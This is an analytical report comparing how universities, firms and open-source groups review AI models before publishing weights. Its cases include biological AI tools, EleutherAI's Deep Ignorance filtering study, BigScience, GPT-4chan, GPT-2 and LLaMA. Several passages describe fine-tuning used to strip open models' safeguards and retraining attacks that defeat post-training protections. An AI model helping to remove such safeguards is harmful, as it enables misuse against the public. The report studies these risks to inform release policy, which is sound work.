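As part of peer review, journals could ask for safety tests while a model's weights are still private, much as the *American Journal of Political Science* runs its authors' code before publishing their papers. The US government's July policy suggests that journals consider stricter review for manuscripts that might involve dangerous gain-of-function work. Journals have more influence over academics than over firms, since an academic's career depends on publishing papers. But machine learning groups usually post a paper online as soon as they finish it, often with the weights, and a journal that insisted on a delay of several months might lose the paper to another journal.

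### Biological models

Academic review matters most in biology. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Pannu (2025) describes biological AI models as models trained on biological data such as sequences, structures and images, whereas chatbots learn from text and pictures made by people. Some biological models predict protein shapes, and others propose new proteins or stretches of DNA. They can speed up the search for drugs and vaccines, but a few might also help someone make a virus or toxin more dangerous.

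Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Universities built most of the models whose developers Epoch AI could identify, followed by research institutes and companies. Companies built a much larger share of the 72 models that Epoch AI considers notable, although these include general language models such as GPT-5.2.

Only 2.5% of the 1,196 models have a documented risk assessment from before release, and 2.3% have a reported test for dangerous capabilities. Leading general language models account for 60% of the risk assessments. The rest are for about a dozen biology-specific models, or roughly 1% of the total. Epoch AI found safeguards, such as restricted access or the removal of dangerous training data, in 95% of the leading language models and 1.4% of the others.

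Most biological models probably need no special review, so this doesn't necessarily mean that firms are more careful than universities. A program that predicts whether a molecule will stick to a particular protein is seldom much use to a terrorist, and only about 23% of the models have public weights. Epoch AI also used an AI model to extract most of its information from papers, so it would have missed any review that the scientists didn't write up. The fairest comparison would be between university and company models that could be used to do similar harm, but outsiders can't easily make it because Epoch AI understandably withholds its detailed safeguard data from the public version of the database.

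The Global Risk Index, from the research organisation RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, comes closer to covering the relevant models. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the researchers collected 1,131 tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of how pathogens behave, and narrowed them down to 57 advanced tools from 24 countries. They scored each tool on how much its abilities could help with misuse and on how mature and available it was, then combined the scores.

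| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red, action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber, consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

The counts of red and amber tools come from RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Zakaria adds that over 60% of the red tools are open source. A figure of 61.5% has also circulated, which corresponds to 8 of the 13 red tools. Reclassifying one tool would change the percentage by almost eight points.

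The claim that only 3% of 375 biological tools have any safeguards, sometimes quoted alongside the 61.5%, appears to come from a different study with a different list of models. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) reported that fewer than 3% of more than 360 models in Epoch AI's earlier dataset had safeguards, and that the most capable models tended to have more. The two figures therefore can't be combined to conclude that 97% of the most dangerous tools are unprotected.

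The index covers 57 advanced tools that the researchers selected, so the 23% doesn't apply to biological models in general. Its design also suggests that tools score higher if they are easy to obtain. If so, open tools are more likely to be red, which would partly explain the finding that most red tools are open. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't disclose which tools it assessed. That may be wise, because a list of the red tools could help people find ones to misuse, but it means the public can't tell how many came from universities.

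Even so, the index and Epoch AI's database together point to a gap in review. Experts have judged several freely available tools to be of high concern, yet risk assessments are very rare in this field, where universities do most of the work. A biosafety committee that found a similar gap in the handling of a dangerous virus would probably step in.

Rules written for large AI companies may not cover models from universities. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* notes that some reporting requirements apply only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, because computing power is a good guide to what a chatbot can do. Nobody knows whether the same is true of biological tools. Epoch AI found that even the largest training runs for biology used about a hundredth of the computing power behind a leading language model, so a dangerous tool from a university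 laboratory could fall far below the reporting threshold.

RAND is developing a risk calculator that might suit a small laboratory better. Scientists would enter what their model can do and how they plan to release it, and the calculator would estimate the risk and suggest safeguards. Using it would be voluntary, and it would not certify that a model is safe. But a group with no security staff could use it in an afternoon, and a supervisor or department head could ask about specific risks in the result before the group uploads the weights.

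Evo 2 shows that a research institute with more resources can do more to review a model before release. The Arc Institute, a California nonprofit that works closely with nearby universities, built the model to read and write DNA. With 40 billion weights, it is one of the largest models in biology. Epoch AI lists it among the few biology-specific models whose developers reported assessing and testing the risks before release.

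Arc took its most important precaution before training, when it left the sequences of certain viruses, including ones that infect people, out of Evo 2's training data so that the model would be less useful to anyone trying to alter them. This was in effect a release decision, because Arc planned to publish the weights and would then be unable to control who asked about dangerous viruses, so it had to limit what the model learned. The omission also makes Evo 2 less helpful to scientists who study those viruses for good reasons.

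OpenAI's attempt to reduce the biology data in gpt-oss had no clear effect on the model's knowledge of biology, but there is reason to expect better results here. Biological information is scattered throughout a chatbot's training text, whereas genetic databases usually record which organism a sequence came from, so a developer can remove a whole group of viruses fairly cleanly. Epoch AI warns that people with the weights can reverse this kind of exclusion, though it did not assess how well any safeguard works. The exclusion makes misuse harder but still possible, which may be acceptable for the present model and not for a more capable successor.

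The company EvolutionaryScale faced the same hazard as the nonprofit institute and took a similar precaution, leaving some viral and other pathogen-related sequences out of the training data for the open-weight version of its protein model ESM3. Most university groups in the field have reported no such precaution.

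## What review do open-source communities apply before publishing weights?

People use "open-source community" for at least three groups that publish weights. Organised collectives such as EleutherAI and BigScience train models from scratch. Individuals working alone adapt and upload models. Thousands of others modify a company's model and publish the new version. Only the collectives are communities in the strict sense, but a count of uploads to Hugging Face can easily include uploads from all three.

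### EleutherAI's reasons for publishing

EleutherAI began in 2020 as an attempt to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered only through an API. InfoQ (2021) described the group as a "decentralized grassroots collective of volunteer researchers". EleutherAI published GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in 2022.

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues that some safety research, such as studying how a model reaches its answers, requires the weights, and that researchers without much money could get a large model only if someone released one. Because GPT-3 had caused no catastrophe, EleutherAI was confident that models of that size were not catastrophically dangerous. It wanted people to study them before much more powerful ones arrived.

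EleutherAI also thought that withholding a model would achieve little. It estimated that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. It argued that any well-funded group could build one if volunteers could do so in their spare time on donated computers. It expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to do over 99% of the harm, and thought nobody could keep the technology from them.

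Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, made a similar case for the larger model. They thought releasing it would do little to speed up the race for more powerful AI, because the organisations racing hardest already had better models, and would mainly help researchers with less money. They also rejected the idea that only companies and governments should have such models, because they considered those institutions far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm. But they stressed that their argument was specific to this release, and urged other developers to think carefully about their own.

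EleutherAI therefore considered whether to publish, and it made its reasons public for anyone to criticise. But it relied much more on argument than on tests. The full results in the GPT-NeoX-20B paper cover language comprehension, arithmetic and exam questions, but not attempts to misuse the model. The 1% and 99% figures are guesses, and they leave out people who could never build a large model but could easily adapt one.

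EleutherAI wrote in advance that it would not release a model with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might be able to do. But such a model would be more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, and a far smaller one could be dangerous.

Several EleutherAI members founded a company, Conjecture, in 2022. Conjecture decided not to publish models by default, though it might make exceptions, while EleutherAI continued to publish. So people who had worked on the same releases adopted different rules in different organisations. This is only weak evidence that the type of organisation matters, because the members most worried about publishing may have been the ones who left.

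### Deep Ignorance

EleutherAI later tested a safeguard much more thoroughly in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint study with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The study tested whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data makes published weights harder to misuse. Developers usually add safeguards after the main training, and these tend to fail within a few hundred steps of retraining. A step is one adjustment of the weights using a small batch of text.

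Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for words from a list, which an AI model compiled from 24,453 documents on biology that people could misuse. If a document contains at least two of the words, a small AI model judges whether it is about a dangerous subject. More than 90% of documents pass the first stage and skip the second, so filtering needs less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

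O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one on all the data. The strictest filter skipped the second stage and dropped every document that the word list flagged. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main training data and 9% of those in a smaller set used at the end of training.

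O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology that stands in for dangerous biology. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the original set of questions, so they left out those that other models could answer from the choices alone.

The filtered models had much less knowledge of these subjects than the unfiltered one, with no apparent loss of ability outside biology. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards could withstand.

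Filtering has important limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, and no defence in the study withstood both retraining and supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not much, but they think an attacker would find it harder to get good material than to pay for the extra computing. Filtering seems to work for precise scientific knowledge but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text. The models were fairly weak, and multiple-choice questions can't measure how much a model would help someone in a laboratory.

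This test was close to the worst-case fine-tuning test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, but it was meant to study a safeguard rather than to decide on a release. O'Brien and colleagues published the weights but withheld the text their filter had removed, because it would have given an attacker a convenient collection of relevant material.

O'Brien and colleagues also described their filter in enough detail for others to check it. OpenAI saw no clear benefit from filtering gpt-oss's data, and Casper and colleagues suggest that the result may depend on how a developer filters. Casper and colleagues find the two cases hard to compare because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues published that figure and also reported a failed experiment. They had trained models on false biology to try to reduce their knowledge, but this often raised the filtered models'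 scores.

EleutherAI is now a non-profit research institute with 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers, and seven of the study's ten authors were at AISI, so volunteers don't deserve all the credit. EleutherAI therefore did its most careful work when it resembled a research institute more than an open-source community.

### BigScience and BigCode

BigScience built BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion weights, on a French public supercomputer and published it in July 2022. More than 1,200 people registered for the project. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, traced direct contributions to 365 of them, from 38 countries.

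The participants formed 30 working groups on subjects such as data, engineering, evaluation, ethics and law. They aimed for consensus, so before moving on, a group was supposed to address every concern from people who were affected by a decision or had relevant expertise. Members could normally read every group's working documents.

Participants also wrote an ethical charter. They debated it in meetings and written comments, then adopted the final version through a questionnaire so that people with little time could take part. At a week-long event, 30 legal scholars studied the laws that might apply in different countries. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the charter and the legal research guided the project's choices.

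Akiki and colleagues contrast this with the habit of training a model first and asking questions later. BigScience did ask many questions early, but it had set out to release a large language model. Its participants seem mainly to have discussed what kind of model to publish and on what terms, rather than whether to publish one.

The supercomputer was also available only for a fixed period, so groups had to work in parallel on tasks that should have been done in sequence. Ideally, for example, they would have agreed how to govern the data before looking for it. When deadlines approached, Hugging Face often provided the resources to get decisions made. Only 24 people answered a survey at the end, but most wanted more steering next time.

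BigCode, a successor project, made it clearer who was in charge. Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow led it jointly, and in May 2023 it released StarCoder, a model with 15.5 billion weights that writes computer code. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) explains that working groups made most decisions, and a steering committee with one leader from each company settled any that the groups could not.

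The two companies contributed the work of about six full-time employees, and Hughes and colleagues estimate that volunteers gave at least as much time. BigCode is a mixed case because volunteers did much of the work but the companies had the final say.

BigCode was particularly careful about its training data, which came from public code on GitHub. It used only code whose licence permitted wide reuse, and built a tool that let programmers check whether the data included their work and ask BigCode to remove it. Forty-four people had opted out by the time StarCoder's data was ready.

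BigCode also paid 1,399 people in 35 countries to mark names, passwords and other private details in 12,000 samples of code. It used the marked samples to train a program that found and masked such details in the rest of the code. It did this before training its language model because nobody had a reliable way to remove particular information from finished weights.

Hughes and colleagues recognise that a code model might help people write malware. The main precautions they describe are StarCoder's licence and BigCode's offer to remove malicious code that people reported in its data. They don't describe a test of how well StarCoder could write malware.

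### Licences that forbid certain uses

BLOOM and StarCoder came with a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which lets people use, alter and share a model for free but forbids certain uses. For example, the licence for SantaCoder, a smaller model that BigCode released before StarCoder, ruled out generating malware. Anyone who shares StarCoder or an altered version must pass on similar restrictions and include a model card at least as good as the original card.

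To write a licence that forbids certain uses, a project has to think about how people might misuse its model, which is a useful part of a review. But a list of forbidden uses doesn't show how good the model would be at any of them.

The licences are also hard to enforce. BigScience was not a legal entity, so it could not have sued anyone in its own name. These licences are also no more likely than Ai2's to deter a criminal. A licence can still give a hosting platform a clear reason to remove a copy that violates it. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes the use of licences to moderate models as creative but potentially unsustainable.

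### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published a model called GPT-4chan. He had retrained EleutherAI's GPT-J on posts from a notoriously racist message board on the website 4chan. He then used the model to run bots that posed as people and wrote more than 30,000 posts on the same board. Kilcher put the weights on Hugging Face with a warning that the model would probably produce offensive text, but did not publish the code for the bots.

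According to The Gradient, the project took about three months, and the messages in its public chat channel contain no discussion of possible harms. Kilcher contacted Hugging Face before the release, but the company missed this chance to review the model. Lewis Tunstall, who works at Hugging Face, later said that its tool for restricting access had not been ready and that the company "probably should have asked him to delay the release".

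In *Decision to Post*, on the model's public discussion page, KCramer did not object to training such a model but asked why Kilcher had let it post unsupervised. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical doctor and safety researcher, added that no ethics board would have approved the experiment, because many of the message board's users were teenagers. Oakden-Rayner wanted researchers to apply for access to the model, as they do for sensitive medical data.

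Kilcher asked for one concrete harm that people could not have caused with GPT-J or the older GPT-2, both of which anyone could already download. This marginal-risk argument has some merit, since a person with the same data and skills could have made a similar model, but releasing GPT-4chan saved would-be harassers the work of making one.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". He explained in KCramer's thread that the company had still decided to keep the model, provided that its page carried warnings and visitors could not try the model there. He thought it might help researchers study toxic text. Other commenters replied that the weights should not stay available while Hugging Face was building a way to restrict them.

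Hugging Face hastily introduced the restriction on 7 June and soon blocked access completely, but it was too late to contain the model. Fortune (2022) reported more than 1,000 downloads before Delangue acted, and The Gradient reported over 1,400 before the company removed access. One user posted a copy on the Internet Archive.

Kilcher had also published test results showing that GPT-4chan scored higher than GPT-3 for truthfulness. The Gradient points out that both models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part of this test. GPT-4chan's small advantage probably meant only that its answers were more random. A reader who only counted published tests would still have given Kilcher credit for this one.

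GPT-4chan was one man's project, so it is weak evidence of how an organised community makes decisions. But it shows a gap in EleutherAI's argument, because Kilcher was not one of the well-funded actors whom nobody could stop, and he relied on GPT-J, which EleutherAI had published. The case doesn't prove that EleutherAI was wrong to release GPT-J, since the harm was small compared with what people fear from more capable models, and the model was useful to many researchers.

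### Modified versions of other people's models

Many people modify open-weight models for good reasons, such as improving a model's Polish-language skills or making it small enough to run on a laptop. But Casper and colleagues report that people have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

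Nobody requires people who publish modified versions of a model to test them first. How much this matters depends partly on what the original developer tested. OpenAI had already built and tested a version of gpt-oss that no longer refused harmful requests, so it had considered most of what a similar version published by someone else could do. If a developer tested only a model that refuses such requests, a modified version may have abilities that nobody has measured.

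It can also be hard to say who is responsible, since a model may pass through several people in different countries before it causes any harm. Casper and colleagues note that each person might introduce a new problem.

Classifying every upload by who posted it would produce a huge number of unreviewed "community" releases. Many would be altered copies of firms' models that keep most of the original abilities. These releases would provide very little evidence of how carefully EleutherAI or BigScience reviews a model it has trained itself.

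### What the hosting platform checks

Most of these models reach the public through Hugging Face or a similar platform, which could in principle refuse them. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes a critic who wanted Hugging Face, "as the model custodian", to set up an ethics review.

Gorwa and Veale found that in 2022 Hugging Face had no content policy that applied to GPT-4chan and no moderation department like those of large social networks. They describe ways platforms have since developed to moderate models, including licences, limits on access, automated checks and public discussion of the rules.

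Hugging Face also scans uploaded files for malware. The scan protects people who download a model, but it doesn't test whether the model could help someone write malware.

Gorwa and Veale explain why models are harder to moderate than ordinary posts. A moderator can watch a video and decide whether it breaks the rules, but a model is also a tool, and the same one might help a researcher detect hate speech and a troll produce it. The platform would have to test the model to find out what it can do. No platform has the resources to test every upload as thoroughly as OpenAI tested gpt-oss.

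Hugging Face generally lets people publish first and deals with problems afterwards, often because someone has complained, so its checks don't amount to pre-release review.

A platform could review a small number of models more closely. It might ask anyone uploading a very large model, or one trained on viral genetic data, which tests they had run, and delay publication if the answers were worrying. Uploaders could still go elsewhere, but many would probably accept a short delay to stay on the most popular site.

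### Public discussion and the power to refuse

Supporters of open development often argue that communities review models more thoroughly because they work in public, where outsiders can notice what the developers missed. The collectives do keep unusually good public records. BigCode let anyone follow the training of its first models online, and Hughes and colleagues published the reasons some programmers gave for removing their code. Public criticism also helped change Hugging Face's mind about GPT-4chan within days.

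But an open process can still leave out important questions.

| Release | Who decided | Main precautions | Limits on access or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI's members | Published argument about risks and benefits | No forbidden uses |
| BLOOM | Working groups, with help from Hugging Face | Ethical charter and legal research | Licence forbids some uses |
| StarCoder | Working groups, then a committee led by two firms | Consent and privacy checks on data | Licence forbids some uses |
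| Deep Ignorance models | EleutherAI and AISI researchers | Filtered data, retraining tests | Removed text kept private |
| GPT-4chan | Kilcher | Warnings, contact with Hugging Face | None until Hugging Face acted |

BigScience and BigCode looked most closely at data, languages, privacy and law, which many of their participants knew well. A community with no specialist in cyber attacks or biology could overlook dangers in those fields, however many people read its documents. Open-source reviewers may similarly neglect code that interests none of them. A firm can hire someone to examine a risk that none of its staff finds interesting.

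The people who discuss a release may also have no power to stop it. BigScience's consensus rule gave many participants a chance to hold up a decision, but neither Akiki and colleagues nor Hughes and colleagues describe a role like that of Debian's release managers, who can delay a release over a serious fault. BigCode's steering committee could presumably have withheld StarCoder, but that decision would have been made by two firms rather than by the community.

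Volunteers have their own reasons to want a release, although having no salary at stake might make it easier for them to object. Akiki and colleagues mention that people joined BigScience partly for visibility, job opportunities and authorship. After more than a year of unpaid work, few would be eager to argue that the model should never be released.

Objecting in public can also expose critics to abuse. After criticising GPT-4chan, Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned. Someone who raises a concern inside a company may annoy a manager but is less likely to face abuse from strangers. Public review depends on people being willing to speak up, so communities may need to offer a private way to raise concerns.

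The collectives published their model weights but kept some data private. BigCode requires researchers to apply for access to its collection of marked-up personal details, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld the biology text that their filter had removed.

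## When different institutions released similar models, who was more careful?

OpenAI's review of gpt-oss is hard to compare with BigCode's review of StarCoder, because the models came out more than two years apart and could do very different things. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to see how dangerous it could become, while BigCode described no test of whether StarCoder could write malware. A fairer comparison uses models of similar size that different institutions released at about the same time. Three such groups appeared between 2019 and 2023, along with an image generator whose makers disagreed about when to publish it. All of these models are now far out of date. GPT-2 could not write news as well as a person, whereas the best open-weight models of 2026 can help people break into computers.

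### GPT-2 and its rivals, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* and said it would not release the full model for fear of malicious use. It published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It released the next two in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. OpenAI was a nonprofit in February and set up a for-profit company in March, so its institutional type changed before the release was complete.

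OpenAI also changed its plan. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), it began calling this a "staged release" only in May. OpenAI doesn't seem to have decided in advance which findings would stop the next stage.

OpenAI made good use of the time between its staged releases of GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI watched forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. Some users talked about misusing GPT-2, but nobody seemed to be writing the code to do it. OpenAI admitted that it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing in private.

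Four outside research groups studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before OpenAI released them. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and the copies produced consistent propaganda for each cause. This test resembled the worst-case fine-tuning test that OpenAI later ran on gpt-oss.

Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found GPT-2's news stories. OpenAI reported average scores out of 10 of 6.07 for the 355-million-weight version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. It treated the small final increase of 0.19 points as a reason to release the largest model. The previous increase was more than three times as big, but OpenAI had already released the 774-million version in August, apparently before Cornell finished this part of the work. Here too, the choice of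 baseline, in this case the 774-million version, made a release look less risky than it might have otherwise.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognised GPT-2's text about 95% of the time, and said this wasn't accurate enough to use alone. If a website received 10,000 articles, 100 of them written by a model, a detector that was right about 95% of each kind would catch 95 of the model's articles but wrongly flag 495 written by people.

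None of these findings stopped the release, and by November stopping it would have made little difference, because three other teams had published models of about the same size. OpenAI said it was completing the staged release partly to give other developers an example to follow. The decision in August mattered more, because OpenAI still said then that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, might change its plans.

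Another team, from the University of Washington and Ai2, built Grover. It had the same design as GPT-2 and also came in a 1.5-billion-weight version, but it wrote news articles on request, with a headline, date and author. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) began with threat modelling, as Microsoft does in its security process, and then had people rate Grover's articles. The raters gave human-written propaganda 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness and Grover's rewrites of it 2.42.

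The Grover team published the smaller versions of its model in June 2019 and asked researchers to apply for the largest. Rowan Zellers, the doctoral student who led the project, wrote in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that more than 30 research teams had received it. He thought the process was far from ideal, because checking each applicant took time and the team had made up the rules "in a completely unilateral way". He suggested that reviewers in the field might one day vote on whether to release a model's weights.

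On 17 September the team let anyone download the largest version. The project's code page, *Grover*, explains that several months had passed and other large models were already public. In the same notice, the team announced that a leading conference had accepted the paper. This partly fits the prediction about universities, since the research group made its own decision and released the full model when its paper was accepted. But the group also studied misuse and released the model in stages, which we had not predicted.

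The two master's students at Brown University were much less cautious. In August 2019 they published the 1.5 billion weights of their own copy of GPT-2, which scored about as well as the original on most of the tests they ran. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy, and that two students with no experience of language models had copied it. They estimated that the computing, which Google donated, was worth about $50,000. They had tried several times, without success, to contact GPT-2's developers with questions.

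The Brown students' announcement reports no tests for misuse. It includes one sample of the model's writing, a long and muddled attack on recycling. Two Brown professors were co-authors, so the students were not acting without the university's knowledge, but there is no sign that anyone outside the group reviewed the release. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) calls the project a "small act of rebellion" and mentions no review, although a positive story about former students might have left one out.

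Both academic teams argued that publication would help defenders, because the best tool for spotting a model's writing was a similar model. There was some evidence for this, as Grover recognised its own articles 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best existing detector. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying.

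OpenAI's experiments later weakened the argument that defenders needed the weights. Solaiman and colleagues based their best detector on RoBERTa, a model that analyses text rather than generating it, and it outperformed a detector based on a GPT-2 model of the same size. Training it took many samples of GPT-2's writing, but OpenAI had published samples from all four versions in May without publishing all the weights. Defenders had a better case for wanting the weights to study retrained copies. After OpenAI retrained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detectors fell to 76%. However, Middlebury's researchers did this kind of work under a private agreement.

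Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained another copy, also on computers that Google lent without a formal application. On 6 June 2019 he said in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He announced on 13 June that he had changed his mind.

*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post that quotes Leahy's explanation at length, describes how he changed his mind. He spent an hour talking to three OpenAI employees and still wanted to publish. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, and came to think that GPT-2 itself was not the main issue. He believed that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers should be used to delaying a release without being mocked for it.

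Leahy gave up little by withholding his copy of GPT-2, which performed much worse than the original. His *Addendum* compares the two models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. A score of 10 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. On one test, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's copy scored 109.47. Leahy thought his copy wrote worse than the smallest GPT-2, and a commenter called his decision purely symbolic. He had also already published a model slightly larger than the biggest one OpenAI had released at the time.

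Still, announcing a date and inviting objections took Leahy almost no effort, and any developer could do the same. He later helped found both EleutherAI and Conjecture, which had opposite rules on publishing.

Salesforce, a large software company, released CTRL in September 2019. With 1.63 billion weights, it was the largest language model that people could then download. *CTRL* (2019) describes several precautions. Experts at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, reviewed the model before release, and the research team tried to imagine how people might misuse it. The download page included a code of conduct with no legal force and an email address where users could report how they were using the model.

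Salesforce then released every version at once. The paper reports no measurements of how well CTRL could write propaganda, although users could control its style and subject more easily than GPT-2's. Zellers had argued that propagandists needed this kind of control above all. But Salesforce had less reason to wait than OpenAI, because the Brown students had already published a model of similar size.

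Other firms were more hesitant. Hugging Face kept its large GPT-2-style model private, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a version about as big as models already available.

OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2, so it is unclear whether the delay was worthwhile. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a similar model at around $20. OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights in 2020 and sold access through an API instead. OpenAI (2024) said it did this partly to respond to misuse more easily and partly to pay for its research, so a firm's decision to withhold weights may reflect commercial motives as well as caution.

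### Copies of GPT-3, 2022

In 2022, four developers shared models roughly the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. The models had different strengths, since BLOOM handled 46 human languages while YaLM-100B concentrated on Russian and English. But all four were fairly close to GPT-3, and their developers faced much the same worries.

Meta announced OPT-175B in May. Anyone could download the smaller versions, while researchers had to apply for the largest and could not use it commercially. Meta tested it for stereotypes, toxic language and unsafe conversation. The model produced toxic text more readily than GPT-3, and Meta concluded that the technology was not ready for commercial products.

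The Russian technology company Yandex released YaLM-100B to everyone in June under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Its announcement was mainly about how its engineers had made training faster and more stable, and apparently reported no tests for misuse.

BigScience followed in July with BLOOM, which anyone could download under a licence that forbade certain uses. In August Tsinghua University, working with the company now called Z.ai, released GLM-130B. People had to fill in a form to get it and could use it only for non-commercial research. A paper that autumn reported tests of GLM-130B for bias and toxic text.

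The two firms were at opposite extremes, with the university and the community between them. Meta was also inconsistent from one model to the next. In November 2022 it released Galactica, a 120-billion-weight model for scientific writing, without requiring researchers to apply for access. It shut down the public demonstration after three days of complaints that the model invented plausible nonsense, but people could still download the weights.

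### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion was based on research by a group at LMU Munich and the company Runway, and Stability AI provided the computing power to train it. Stability AI planned to let people use the model on its servers before publishing the weights. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version appeared, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

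On 20 October 2022, two months after the official release of Stable Diffusion, Runway published the next version, 1.5, on Hugging Face. Stability AI called this a leak of its intellectual property and asked Hugging Face to remove the model. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that a Runway researcher and one from LMU Munich had created Stable Diffusion, and thanked Stability AI for providing the computing power. Stability AI soon withdrew the request.

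Daniel Jeffries, an executive at Stability AI, wrote that the company had been waiting because regulators and the public wanted it to do more to prevent illegal and harmful uses. This may well have been sincere, since the company removed nude images from the training data for version 2 a month later. But it also had a commercial interest in controlling the release. Neither firm offered much evidence about whether version 1.5 was more dangerous than the version people already had.

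Stability AI and Runway are both firms and had the same model, but Runway published it while Stability AI held back, so institutional type can't explain the difference. Stability AI's caution didn't prevent the release, because Runway had the file and believed it had the right to publish it. The university group played no visible part in the decision.

More time before release might not have helped unless someone had used it to check the training data. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the collection of image links that supplied Stable Diffusion's training data, included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Tests of the finished model could easily have missed this. Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024, long after others had copied it.

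### LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna, 2023

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights. Meta tested the models for toxic text, stereotypes and false answers, and granted researchers access case by case, as it had for OPT-175B. The weights leaked about a week later, and Meta lost control over who had them.

Checking applicants gives less protection as more of them are approved, because every approved person receives a complete copy. Suppose each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others. With 30 recipients, roughly the number of teams that received Grover, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or 3%. With 1,000 recipients it is 63%. Solaiman and colleagues warned in 2019 that each additional partner made a leak more likely.

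On 13 March a group at Stanford University announced Alpaca. They had trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model. The project cost less than $600. Stanford published the examples and the training code, but held back the weights while it asked Meta for guidance. It also offered a public demonstration with a content filter, but soon took the demonstration down because of the cost and the filter's weaknesses.

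Holding back the weights made little difference, because within days volunteers had used Stanford's examples to train their own versions, and anyone with a leaked copy of LLaMA could do the same.

A group led by the University of California, Berkeley, announced Vicuna on 30 March. They had trained a larger LLaMA model on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, for around $300. They warned that they had not done enough to make the model safe or truthful, and published its weights a few days later in an unusual form. For each weight, they gave only the difference between Vicuna's value and LLaMA's, so a user had to add the two together:

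Vicuna = LLaMA + published difference

Publishing a file that was useless without LLaMA respected Meta's licence. But it didn't really restrict access, because by April Meta no longer controlled LLaMA and anyone could find a copy. Stanford later released Alpaca's weights in the same way.

Stanford hesitated longer than the Berkeley group before releasing its model, although both were academic teams with small budgets and nearly the same starting material. Neither team appears to have tested whether its model could help someone cause serious harm, and Meta's published tests of LLaMA did not cover that either.

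### Comparing the cases

The table covers the checklist items on which the cases differ most. "None reported" means only that the developer did not describe any.

| Release | Who decided | Tests or study of possible harm | Outsiders involved before full release | Access to the largest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI, a nonprofit and then a firm | Monitoring of forums, detection, retraining for propaganda | Four research partners | Withheld for nine months |
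| Grover, 2019 | University and Ai2 researchers | Threat model, human ratings, detection | More than 30 research teams | By application for three months |
| OpenGPT-2, 2019 | Brown students and professors | None reported | None reported | Open at once |
| Leahy's copy, 2019 | One student | None reported | Advice from OpenAI and MIRI staff | Never released |
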